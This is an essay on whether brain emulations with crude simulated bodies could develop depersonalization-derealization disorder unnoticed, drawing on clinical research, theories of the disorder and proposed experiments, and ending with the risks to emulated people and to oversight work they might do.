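*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a survey of 65 people with locked-in syndrome. Seventy-two percent of respondents said they were happy, and 82 percent were satisfied with their personal relationships. But only 21 percent spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40 percent were dissatisfied with their social participation. Fifty-eight percent would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, and 7 percent wished for euthanasia.

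The well-being of people with locked-in syndrome also seems to last. For *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2015), Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues surveyed 39 people in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly three quarters reported a stable or better quality of life, and how disabled they were in 2007 did not predict how they felt six years later. On one of the measures, the Anamnestic Comparative Self-Assessment, people rate their current life against the best and worst periods they can remember, so the score does not assume that paralysed and healthy people value the same things. A review by Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, found that quality of life is generally better than carers and relatives think.

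Such surveys miss people who die early or become too ill or unhappy to answer, so the true picture is probably somewhat worse. Happiness is also a poor measure of depersonalization. Damasio suggested in *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999) that locked-in patients may be surprisingly calm because their brains can no longer express emotions through the body and so receive less emotional feedback from it. If he is right, some of their contentment could be mild emotional numbing.

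Marie-Christine Nizzi and colleagues asked about identity more directly. They gave 44 people with long-term locked-in syndrome and 20 healthy medical professionals a 15-item questionnaire about whether they still felt like themselves, how they experienced their bodies, and whether their lives had meaning. Patients' sense of identity was correlated with how they experienced their bodies, so a paralysed body still seemed to matter to who they felt they were. Lenggenhager and colleagues cite this research as evidence that locked-in patients feel less ownership of their bodies, as their own patients with spinal cord injuries did. However, this feeling is only part of depersonalization, and a person can have it while remaining sure that they are real.

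### How far the comparison goes

These cases make it unlikely that any large loss of bodily signals reliably causes DPDR. If it did, neurologists who treat spinal cord injuries should see the disorder routinely, and the patients in Rome should have scored far higher than 41. A moderate increase in risk is still possible, since most of the studies did not measure depersonalization. Those on autonomic failure mainly tested judgement and emotion, those on Roger tested self-recognition and agency, and those on locked-in syndrome mostly measured happiness.

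It is also unclear how much bodily input a person would have to lose to disturb their sense of self. Every patient kept some responsive input, and even a small amount may be enough to sustain a normal sense of self. Nobody has studied a conscious person whose brain received no bodily signals at all, and it is hard to see how such a person could be kept alive.

Patients' long experience of a normal body is often given as a reason they stay well. An emulation of an adult would have the same experience, so patients could still be a reasonable guide to how it would fare. It is less clear whether the protection lasts. Roger had lived with his condition for about 30 years, and two of the patients in Rome with theirs for more than 17, but the signals they still received may have kept their sense of the body up to date.

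Patients also know what is wrong with them, which should protect them if frightening interpretations make depersonalization last, as Hunter and colleagues propose. Someone whose legs go numb after a car crash has an obvious explanation that their doctors will confirm. Without a diagnosis, the same sensations might be more likely to lead to lasting depersonalization.

Conflict between signals may matter more than the amount of signal lost. Lenggenhager and colleagues cite studies in which people who suddenly lost their sense of balance reported more depersonalization than healthy people, apparently because signals from their eyes and inner ears conflicted. They think a similar conflict explains their own results, since a paralysed person can see legs that they cannot feel. They prefer this to the idea that the brain compares the injured body with an outdated memory of it, because patients'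 scores were unrelated to the time since injury. Across all participants, injured or not, people who judged the position of a hidden finger less consistently also scored higher on the Cambridge scale (a correlation of 0.47), but the researchers did not design that task to measure position sense and advise caution.

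## Whether thin signals would push an emulation into depersonalization

People who lose bodily signals do not seem to develop DPDR routinely, and conflicting signals may do more harm than lost ones. A simulated body with thin signals could cause loss, conflict or both, depending on which shortcuts its designers took. The table applies the six theories of DPDR to the four kinds of thin signal. Every entry is an inference, because the theorists were trying to explain DPDR in patients.

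| Account | Absent | Constant | Mismatched | Unresponsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seth and colleagues | Unreality, even at rest | Unreality at rest, anxiety during fright | Anxiety, then unreality if predictions become vague | Some unreality, because the signal varies but carries no news |
| Gatus and colleagues | Passing unreality | Passing unreality | Lasting unreality if the errors are erratic | Lasting unreality if the signal varies unpredictably |
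| Saini and colleagues | No episode, unless the silence causes alarm | No episode | Episodes if the body signals alarm in calm surroundings | Episodes if the alarm will not stop |
| Gerrans | Emotions feel empty | Emotions feel empty | Emotions feel wrong or weak | Emotions feel empty |
| Deane and colleagues | Some loss of control | Little effect if the constant state is comfortable | Some loss of control | Greatest loss of control |
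| Ciaunica and colleagues | More checking of the body | More checking of the body | The person's own sensations stand out | More checking of the body |

### A pulse that stays at 70

Suppose a simulated heart always reports 70 beats per minute. While the emulated person rests, their brain also predicts 70, so there is no error. Then a car swerves towards them. Their brain orders a faster heartbeat and predicts 120, but the signal stays at 70, and the error is 50 for as long as the fright lasts. If the prediction and the signal both have a variance of 25, the brain estimates a rate of 95, which matches neither the rate it ordered nor the rate the heart reports. A living brain could shrink the error by driving the heart harder, but the emulated brain can't, because the signal is fixed.

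The brain could still learn to remove the error in one of two ways. First, it might give the signal less weight. If the person is frightened 5 percent of the time, the squared error averages 5 percent of 2,500, or 125. If the brain treated this as noise, it would raise the signal's variance from 25 to 150, and at the next fright it would estimate a heart rate of about 113. The person might then feel a pounding heart that does not exist, much like Damasio's "as if" version of a bodily state. Second, the brain might learn that this heart never speeds up, and predict 70 even during a fright. The person would then feel fear without the pounding, as people with pure autonomic failure may do.

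The theories disagree about what this person would feel. For Seth and colleagues, a constant pulse carries no information, so it could make someone feel unreal even at rest. The other accounts predict little trouble until something happens. During a fright, Seth and colleagues would expect anxiety, because the prediction error is large and persistent. Gerrans would expect emptiness, because the brain keeps predicting a feeling that does not come. Gatus and colleagues would probably expect the strangeness to pass, because the error is the same every time and the brain can learn it.

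### Why a flat body would not start an episode in the silencing model

The agent in Saini and colleagues' simulation dissociates when its bodily readings are far from what it expects, and a flat, calm body produces exactly the readings the agent initially expects. With the published settings and all seven bodily channels at 20, the probability of dissociating is far below one in a million. An episode requires high arousal that the agent sees no way to escape, so thin signals alone do not start one.

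The researchers did not simulate a calm body in dangerous surroundings, but their equations cover that case. If the seven bodily channels stay at 20 while the three outer channels read 80, the agent infers that it is safe, because the calm channels outweigh the alarming ones, and it doesn't dissociate. A real person whose body stayed calm as a car came at them would know they were in danger, but they might feel less afraid than they should. That would resemble emotional numbing, but it would come from trusting the body's signals rather than suppressing them.

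In these equations, bodily readings far below what the agent expects trigger dissociation just as readings far above do. Suppose the agent has already concluded that it is in danger and expects readings of 80. If they suddenly drop to 20, it dissociates, and its estimate stays at about 78. Similarly, if a simulated heart cut out during a fright, the person might go on feeling alarmed in a calm body. In this model, silencing bodily signals preserves whatever the brain already expected, so it produces numbness only if the brain expected calm.

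### A body that will not calm down

Suppose the simulated heart speeds up with fear but does not slow down when the person rests or breathes slowly. Their pulse stays at 120 whatever they try. Both Saini and colleagues and Deane and colleagues would expect a risk of depersonalization, since the person is highly aroused and has lost control over their own state. A half-finished body that can raise arousal but not lower it may therefore be riskier than one that never raises it.

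Deane and colleagues add that the loss of control spreads from one level to the next only if the person keeps resisting, still strongly wanting the distress to stop while learning that nothing stops it. Losing control in one area need not weaken a person's general confidence. An emulated person who could not calm their heart, but could still work, talk to friends and walk about, might at first lose confidence only in their ability to control their heart.

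Bad timing would cause a different kind of problem. If the pulse signal is accurate but always arrives ten seconds late, the error is 50 for the first ten seconds of a sudden fright, and 50 in the opposite direction for ten seconds after the heart slows. The brain could probably learn this pattern. In Gatus and colleagues' view, a delay that jumped between one and thirty seconds would be worse, because the errors would be erratic as well as large.

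Timing also matters in Ciaunica and colleagues' account. The brain presumably has to predict the sensations its own actions cause in order to turn them down, so a breath or footstep felt at the wrong moment might stand out as if somebody else had caused it. *It Is Movement All the Way Down*, which restates the account, treats the disrupted integration of inner and outer signals as central to depersonalization. It quotes a patient who felt "on autopilot in somebody else's body", a description that could partly fit an emulated person in a generic body.

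### From waking up to a settled state

The course described below is also an inference, based on the theories and on how people get used to artificial limbs.

A newly emulated person would wake in an unfamiliar body, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought they might need time and effort to learn to use it, since even standing depends on a close interplay between mechanics and nerve signals. New users of artificial limbs also have to adapt, and *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* describes research in which successful users came to experience the limb either as part of the body or as a tool. But phantom limbs can last for decades, so the brain does not always update its model of the body when a part is lost. An emulated person might have something like a phantom of the whole inside of their body, with a remembered heartbeat and stomach. Nearly everyone would presumably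 feel strange at first, whether or not they were developing DPDR.

An emulated person may also be under severe stress, confined to a few virtual rooms and dependent on strangers to keep them running. Severe stress often triggers depersonalization in people with ordinary bodies, so first episodes would be likely even with an excellent simulated body. Gatus and colleagues would expect derealization to come first, with the person blaming their surroundings, and they would be partly right because those surroundings are simulated.

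The risk of later dissociation depends on how the first episodes end. Under Saini and colleagues' habit rule, an agent that dissociates in all of 100 frights raises its prior probability of dissociating from 0.5 percent to about 34 percent. The figure is about 17 percent if it dissociates in half of them and about 2 percent if it dissociates in five. A body that let the person calm down in the ordinary way would keep this probability low.

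### Drift or adjustment

An emulated person might develop chronic depersonalization because a faulty simulated body, unlike a drug or a panic attack, does not go away. Every fright would repeat the same error, and the brain would have no periods of normal bodily signals in which to learn otherwise.

A body that is too comfortable might add to the problem. When Grimbly and colleagues made their simulated forager seek food and water more strongly as its needs grew, it visited a narrower range of bodily states. Its learned model of those states was slightly better, but its model of the rest stayed close to its vague starting assumptions. An emulated person who never got cold, tired or hungry would also experience a narrow range of states. They would begin with a lifetime of good predictions, which the forager lacked, but those predictions might become vague through disuse.

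An emulation might adjust to thin signals, because brains are good at learning regular errors. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the link between an emulated brain and its body to a cochlear implant, which turns sound into signals for the auditory nerve, and suggest that the link could improve as either the brain or the interface adapts. An emulation could have an advantage, because engineers could keep altering its body to suit its brain. The patients who lose bodily signals also suggest that adjustment is possible, although each of them keeps some responsive input.

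An emulation must be able to learn in order to drift or adjust, and early ones might not be able to. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing power needed for two versions of a human emulation. Both left out long-term changes to synapses, so neither could form new memories. Such an emulation could not get used to its body, but it could not form a habit of dissociating either, and its thousandth fright would produce the same error of 50 as its first. The argument that an adequate body is enough assumes that the brain can adapt to that body, so the argument does not apply to such an emulation.

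An emulation that learns normally seems more likely to adjust than to drift into depersonalization if the signals are constant or if the missing ones are not needed for basic regulation. Drift seems more likely if the body can raise alarms that the person cannot stop, especially if the person is also confined. Both judgements are uncertain, because nobody knows how much responsive input a brain needs.

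### Faults in the emulated brain that would look the same

An emulated person could feel numb and unreal for reasons unrelated to the body. The most likely causes involve neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin that change how neurons respond to other signals. Zanichelli and colleagues left them out of both their computing estimates. They also note that researchers know of hundreds of neuromodulatory signals but have sensors for only a small fraction of them. One of their examples is oxytocin, which influences the bond between mothers and newborns. An emulated mother whose oxytocin signalling was slightly wrong might lose some of her affection for her child, and a psychiatrist could mistake this for the numbing in DPDR.

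Some neuromodulator errors might cause depersonalization directly. Saini and colleagues report that researchers have linked DPDR to increased availability of serotonin and glutamate. An emulation with the wrong balance of these chemicals could feel unreal from its first moment, even if its simulated body were perfect.

Faulty learning rules would work more slowly. These rules determine how synapses change over hours and days, and researchers understand them less well than how neurons fire. The 2026 memo that doubted whether emulations would arrive in time to help with advanced AI compares the effect of slightly wrong rules to chronic drug exposure. The person would be recognisably similar, but with altered learning, emotional regulation and personality. The memo's evidence is that antidepressants alter emotional processing, tranquillisers impair memory and lost sleep disrupts learning, whereas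 patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. An emulation with this fault might wake up feeling well and become numb over several weeks, and drift caused by a poor simulated body would look the same.

The emulation might also have inherited DPDR from the person whose brain was scanned, or the scan might have damaged the circuits that produce a sense of self. *Altered Self‐Referential‐Related Brain Regions in Depersonalization‐Derealization Disorder*, a brain-imaging study of patients, suggests that a fault at any level of self-processing could disturb the brain's predictions about the body. If so, disturbed bodily predictions would not show where the fault began.

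Engineers could test for a bodily cause by attaching a better body. If the person recovered within days, the old body was probably the cause, though some episodes pass without treatment. If the person did not recover, the fault might be in the brain, or the old body might have caused a habit that persisted. To tell which, engineers could run a copy saved before the first episode, with the better body from the start. If the copy stayed well, that would suggest the old body was the cause, while numbness on the same schedule would suggest a fault in the brain. The test might take weeks if the learning rules were at fault.

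This test is harder to interpret for hormones. The simulated body supplies the cortisol, but the emulated brain supplies the receptors that respond to it, and an error in either could have the same effect.

### What the theories imply for design

Most of the accounts support making the body responsive before making it detailed. A crude heart that speeds up with fear and slows with rest would provide Seth and colleagues' informative signals, Gerrans's expected feelings and Deane and colleagues' sense of control, while a detailed stomach that did not respond to meals would provide none of them. Saini and colleagues' model also implies that designers should build each alarm together with whatever normally ends it. If fear can raise the pulse, then slow breathing, rest and reassurance should be able to lower it from the first day.

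Gradual change should be easier on the person than sudden change, because in the silencing model the penalty for an error grows with the square of the error. With a variance of 25, a sudden shift of 50 beats per minute gives a penalty of 50. Ten shifts of 5 give 0.5 each, or 5 in total, if the brain adjusts between them. Engineers could therefore record the person's pulse, breathing and temperature before the scan, start the simulated body from those recordings, and move towards a simpler body in small steps. If Gerrans is right that the relevant predictions barely adapt, small steps would only postpone the problem, and the engineers would have to supply the missing signals.

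The person also needs a way to act on distress. Saini and colleagues suggest that seeking help might work even during an episode, and that it can work through touch, sight or sound. An emulated person could have somebody to call at any hour, a door they can open, and the right to ask for changes to their body. A button that muted the heartbeat would relieve panic at once, but its benefit is more doubtful, because pressing it would be the same response as dissociation in the model, and the person might come to rely on it.

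Ciaunica and colleagues' account counts against some of this advice, because a person who keeps adjusting their body also keeps attending to it. Attention makes flaws in a simulation easier to notice. Sandberg and Bostrom cite research in which people missed 20 percent changes in an object's length when they were not paying attention to it, but only 3 percent changes when they were. If bodily signals work similarly, an emulated person with an absorbing job might be comfortable in a body that would disturb someone told to examine it. Designers who took this account seriously would make the body adjust itself unobtrusively and offer the controls only when the person wanted them.

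### An experiment to tell the theories apart

Gatus and colleagues wrote that the ideal test of their theory would disrupt the signals from a person's heartbeat, but that this would be invasive and difficult. In an emulation, the same disruption would take a small change to the code. Researchers could also start several copies of the same emulated person from the same moment and give each a different body, which would remove most of the differences between people that complicate studies of patients.

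| Body | What the heart signal does | Who predicts the most depersonalization |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Follows fear, rest and breathing | Nobody; this is the comparison |
| Constant | Stays at 70 | Seth and colleagues, Gerrans |
| Erratic | Is accurate, but arrives between 1 and 30 seconds late | Gatus and colleagues, Ciaunica and colleagues |
| Alarm only | Rises with fear and does not fall with rest | Saini and colleagues, Deane and colleagues |

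Each copy would spend several days alternating between quiet rest, emotional events such as a call from a relative, and mild frights in calm surroundings. Researchers would ask about depersonalization and derealization separately at fixed times. They could also measure how strongly the brain responds to each heartbeat, as *Altered Self‐Referential‐Related Brain Regions in Depersonalization‐Derealization Disorder* proposes for testing the theory in patients.

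Accounts that share a row in the table need a further comparison.

- **Seth and colleagues against Gerrans.** The copy with the constant pulse should feel unreal during rest if Seth and colleagues are right, and mainly during the emotional events if Gerrans is.
- **Gatus and colleagues against Ciaunica and colleagues.** Each copy could spend half of every day monitoring its body and the other half on an absorbing task. A large difference between the halves would support the account based on self-attention. If the erratic delay did its damage regardless of the task, that would favour the account based on variable errors.
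- **Saini and colleagues against Deane and colleagues.** The copy with the constant pulse could sit through loud noises that it cannot stop. Its bodily readings would stay calm, so the silencing model predicts no episode, while a theory based on lost control predicts one.

Copies of one person would show only how that person reacts, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with copies of several people. People who depersonalized easily before their scans might react quite differently from people who had never depersonalized.

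Such experiments also raise an ethical problem that a better protocol cannot remove. If emulations have experiences, each copy is a person whom the researchers are deliberately trying to make feel unreal. Volunteers should be free to stop at any time, but a copy that knows it can stop is no longer trapped, and tests of two of the theories depend partly on the copy feeling trapped. Researchers could limit the uncontrollable periods to a few minutes and let the copy leave between them. Many volunteers would probably accept this, but the experiment could miss an effect that takes weeks to build up.

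## Whether the condition could pass unnoticed

The last claim in the argument is that nobody would notice the condition, and the history of DPDR in living people gives this some support. Murphy reports that patients wait 7 to 12 years on average for a correct diagnosis. That average excludes people who are never correctly diagnosed, who seem to be the large majority.

Michal, Beutel and Grobe (2010), in *How often is the Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder diagnosed in the outpatient health-care service?*, found from a German health insurer's records that doctors had recorded the diagnosis for about 7 in 100,000 insured people in 2006. Surveys suggest that about 1,000 in 100,000 have the disorder, so roughly one in 140 people with it had a recorded diagnosis. The German clinical guideline, Michal, Eckhardt-Henn and colleagues (2014), *Diagnostik und Behandlung des Depersonalisations-Derealisationssyndroms*,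 gives a more cautious estimate of no more than one in 100.

The comparison is rough because a year of records misses people who did not see a doctor about their symptoms that year, and questionnaires count some people whom a clinician would not diagnose. But even if the surveys overstated the disorder tenfold, 13 out of 14 people with it would have had no diagnosis on record. The records are also 20 years old, though *Die Depersonalisations-Derealisationsstörung* (Michal, 2024) still describes the disorder as common and rarely diagnosed.

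### Why doctors miss it

Patients struggle to say what is wrong. In *Describing the indescribable*, Černis, Freeman and Ehlers (2020) interviewed 12 people with psychosis about their dissociative experiences, and argue that clinicians overlook dissociation partly because its symptoms are hard to identify. Many patients with depersonalization-derealization disorder (DPDR) see the wrong specialist first. If the world looks flat, like a film, they may suspect an eye disease, while others fear a brain tumour, but the ophthalmologist or neurologist finds nothing. Some patients don't mention their symptoms at all because they are afraid people will think they are mad.

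Psychiatrists who do hear about the symptoms usually attribute them to another illness. In Michal and colleagues' series of 223 patients in Mainz, 85 percent also had a depressive disorder and 43 percent an anxiety disorder. Only 21 had no other psychiatric diagnosis. Many clinicians regard the feeling of unreality as a by-product of the other illness, even when it has lasted all day for years, and a few mistake it for psychosis.

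Their reasoning is understandable. Among the depressed patients without DPDR in the same study, those with worse depression tended to have worse depersonalization (a correlation of 0.46). The correlation was only 0.25 among the patients with DPDR. A doctor who mostly sees patients without DPDR will learn to expect feelings of unreality to ease as the depression does.

Patients' manner can mislead doctors too. According to the German guideline, many patients seem untouched by their condition, but when asked they usually describe immense suffering.

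### What tests of thinking show

People might judge an emulated person mainly by their work, so it matters how well people with DPDR think. In a 2000 study led by Orna Guralnik, Simeon and colleagues gave 15 patients and 15 healthy people six hours of tests. None of the patients had taken medication in the five weeks beforehand.

| Task | Patients compared with healthy people |
|---|---|
| General intelligence | No reliable difference |
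| Working out a sorting rule that keeps changing | No reliable difference |
| Matching photographs of faces | No reliable difference |
| Copying a pattern with blocks | Worse |
| Recalling a passage with more detail than most people can retain | Worse |
| Remembering abstract figures and pairs of colours | Worse |
| Spotting target letters on a clear screen | No reliable difference |
| Spotting target letters on a speckled screen | Worse, mostly because they missed targets |
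| Recalling words such as "dreamy" that they had not tried to learn | Better |

The patients seemed to have trouble taking in new information, especially when there was a lot of it or it was hard to see. Once they had taken it in, they could reason with it normally. They were also no more likely than the others to flag as the letter task went on.

Small samples could have hidden other differences. For example, the healthy group scored 10 points higher on the non-verbal half of the intelligence test, but the gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a brain-scanning study from the same year, Simeon and colleagues found no difference between eight patients and 24 healthy people on a set of cognitive tests or a word-learning task, though a sample of eight patients could reveal only a large deficit.

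Later work also suggests that the problem appears mainly during harder tasks. In *Altered orientation of spatial attention in depersonalization disorder*, Adler, Beutel and colleagues (2014) showed people a cue that pointed, sometimes wrongly, to where an object was about to appear. Patients and healthy people performed alike when they only had to detect the object, but when they had to tell one kind of object from another, the cue's accuracy affected the patients' speed less. Adler and colleagues think that patients respond more strongly to unexpected events, which might help in a dangerous place but feel like distractibility in an office.

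Patients report more difficulty than their scores show. In *Alexithymia, absorption, and cognitive failures in depersonalization disorder* (Simeon, Giesbrecht and colleagues, 2009), 46 patients reported about as many everyday mental lapses as 21 people with post-traumatic stress disorder, and more than healthy people. *DMN network and neurocognitive changes associated with dissociative symptoms*, a 2025 research plan, summarises studies that link dissociation to poorer memory, attention and self-control. But most of that evidence concerns dissociation in general, and one review it cites attributes the loss of detail in people's memories to depression.

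An emulated person with deficits of this size could probably pass as competent, particularly if they read clean text and could look things up. Tests would not easily detect the condition either. In Guralnik's study, scores on the block task alone correctly classified 68 percent of people as patients or healthy volunteers, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding two memory scores raised the figure to 80 percent, but the researchers fitted the formula for combining the scores to the same 30 people, so it would presumably do worse on new ones. It would be better to test the person before the scan and again afterwards, although any error in the emulated brain could also lower the second score.

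People with DPDR can score well on tests and still cope badly at work. The patients in Mainz had more schooling than the depressed patients but were more often unemployed (22 against 15 percent), and they rated the disruption to their work or studies at 7.9 out of 10. They had sought out a specialist clinic, so they were probably more severely affected than most. A living person who cannot cope can take sick leave or resign, but an emulated person who could do neither would go on producing work, and their managers would lose two of the clearest signs that something was wrong.

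### Why an emulated person would probably complain

The definition of depersonalization disorder requires distress or impairment, so there is always something to report or observe. An emulated person who was numb but neither distressed nor impaired would not meet the definition, but their numbness could still matter to people who rely on their judgement.

Intact reality testing also makes a complaint likely, because the person knows that something has changed. Some patients cannot remember a time before their symptoms, but an emulated adult could compare their present state with decades of ordinary feeling, remembered up to the day of the scan. DPDR can weaken this comparison by making memories less vivid and harder to recognise as one's own, but someone whose memory of a wedding no longer feels vivid still knows that they cried at it.

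Patients do complain. At the Mainz clinic, 93 percent of patients had already consulted a doctor or psychotherapist about the unreality, and 97 percent wanted counselling for it. These figures overstate how willing sufferers generally are to speak, because most of these patients had found the clinic by searching the internet for their symptoms, and nobody knows how many sufferers never tell anyone. *Depersonalisation-derealisation as a transdiagnostic treatment target* describes a similar pattern in Britain, where patients formed a growing movement, the delay in diagnosis came up in the House of Commons in 2019, and a charity called Unreal, founded in 2020, soon had more requests for help than it could handle.

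Engineers could also inspect an emulated brain more thoroughly than a doctor can inspect a patient's. At present they would not know what to look for, since scans of the insula have not reliably distinguished people with depersonalization from healthy people. A recording of the same person's brain, made before it was scanned for emulation, would give a better baseline, but a difference from it might reflect many different faults.

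### How a complaint could fail

Numbness itself is unlikely to keep an emulated person quiet, since patients with depersonalization are concerned enough to spend years looking for help. A likelier problem is that the person would say in a calm, pleasant voice that they feel dead inside, and listeners would give more weight to the voice than to the words.

The lack of a trusted way to report symptoms is a more serious risk. Living patients fear that others will think them mad. An emulated person could have worse fears, since the people who receive the complaint might be able to pause them, edit their brain or replace them with an earlier copy. They might also doubt that complaining would achieve anything. *Dispositional Traits, Characteristic Adaptations, and Narrative Identity Reconstructions* analysed the life stories of 19 people with self-reported DPDR and found that they dwelt on isolation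 and on feeling unable to influence events. Somebody independent of the operators would have to ask emulated people about their symptoms, because providing a form would not be enough. The guideline's remark that patients describe their suffering when asked suggests that this would work well.

Operators who profit from an emulation's work would have a reason to ignore its complaints, since resting it for a month could leave thousands of expensive chips idle. Clinical evidence can't show how often they would do so, because doctors who miss DPDR gain nothing by it. It does show that even well-meaning people miss the disorder, and a financial motive would make that more likely.

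The most likely failure is that people would hear an emulation complain of depersonalization and put it down to normal adjustment. Doctors already do something similar when they blame the condition on anxiety or depression, and some patients report being told that the feeling comes from stress and will go away. The explanation would be far more convincing for an emulation, because almost everyone would expect a person to feel strange in a new body. Reassuring people before the scan that the feeling usually passes would also give everyone a reason to wait.

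*Depersonalisation and derealisation* (Hunter, Charlton and David, 2017), a guide for doctors that Charlton co-wrote as a patient, advises that symptoms lasting less than a couple of weeks are common and need no treatment, and that persistent ones call for a referral. Operators could adopt a similar limit. In Mainz, Michal and colleagues made the diagnosis only after at least a month of continuous symptoms, so a month might be a reasonable point at which to stop attributing the feeling to adjustment and examine the simulated body. The month would have to be measured in the emulated person's own time, because somebody running at ten times normal speed would live through it in three days, and an engineer who checked in once a week would be too late.

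A standard questionnaire might not show whether an emulated person has depersonalization. The two-question version of the Cambridge scale catches 79 percent of people with clinically significant depersonalization and wrongly flags 14 percent of others. One of its questions asks whether the person's surroundings feel unreal, and an emulated person in a virtual room could truthfully answer yes. Patients say that the world looks "as if" it were a stage set, which shows doctors that they know it isn't one. An emulated person's surroundings really would be artificial, so listeners could mistake a symptom for an accurate description. It would be more useful to ask whether the room seems less vivid than it did in the first week, or whether an old friend's voice still feels familiar.

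On the clinical evidence, then, complete silence is improbable, while months or years of complaints that lead nowhere are quite plausible.

### What a missed case could cost

The main harm to the emulated person is time spent in a state that most patients find tormenting. Many feel cut off from everyone and believe they are missing their own lives. A quarter of the patients in Mainz had been in hospital for psychiatric or psychosomatic treatment in the previous year, compared with 11 percent of the depressed patients. Researchers have also linked dissociation in general to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, although the links do not show which causes which.

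A missed case also goes untreated. The German guideline describes a 12-week trial of lamotrigine in men with DPDR and no other psychiatric disorder. Depersonalization scores at least halved in 26 of 36 men on the drug and 6 of 32 on placebo, a much better result than in the earlier trial with nine patients. According to Michal, missing the disorder leads to the wrong treatment and a chronic course. Delay might be especially needless for an emulated person, whose problem could have a simple remedy, such as making the simulated heart slow down at rest. If the silencing account is right, each episode would make the next one easier to trigger, so a repair that worked in the first week might not work in the second year.

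Copying could multiply the harm. Operators would naturally copy the emulated people who worked hard and caused no trouble, and somebody who had stopped complaining could look like a good choice. Every copy would start out numb, and a thousand copies running for a year would add up to a thousand years of illness from one missed case, if emulations have experiences.

The people relying on the emulation would face a different problem. Numbness may change how a person makes choices, though the evidence for that is thin. The cognitive findings suggest a more ordinary risk, that the emulated person might miss things. In the letter task, patients' errors were mostly missed targets, and an emulated person supervising an AI system would be there largely to notice problems. Fifteen patients looking at a speckled screen are weak evidence about someone reading activity logs, but the task does test a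 relevant skill.

Copies would also weaken any safeguard that depended on several reviewers agreeing. If ten copies of one trusted person approved a decision, they might agree only because all ten had missed the same warning or failed to feel uneasy. Once someone discovered the fault, the operators would have to recheck every decision the copies had made since it began, and they might not know when that was.

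Operators who became too alert to DPDR could make the opposite mistake. If an emulated supervisor objected to a profitable plan and also reported feeling unreal, operators could easily use the diagnosis as an excuse to ignore the objection. Patients with DPDR reason about as well as other people, so a report of feeling unreal is a reason to examine the simulated body, but it doesn't justify dismissing what the person says about the plan.
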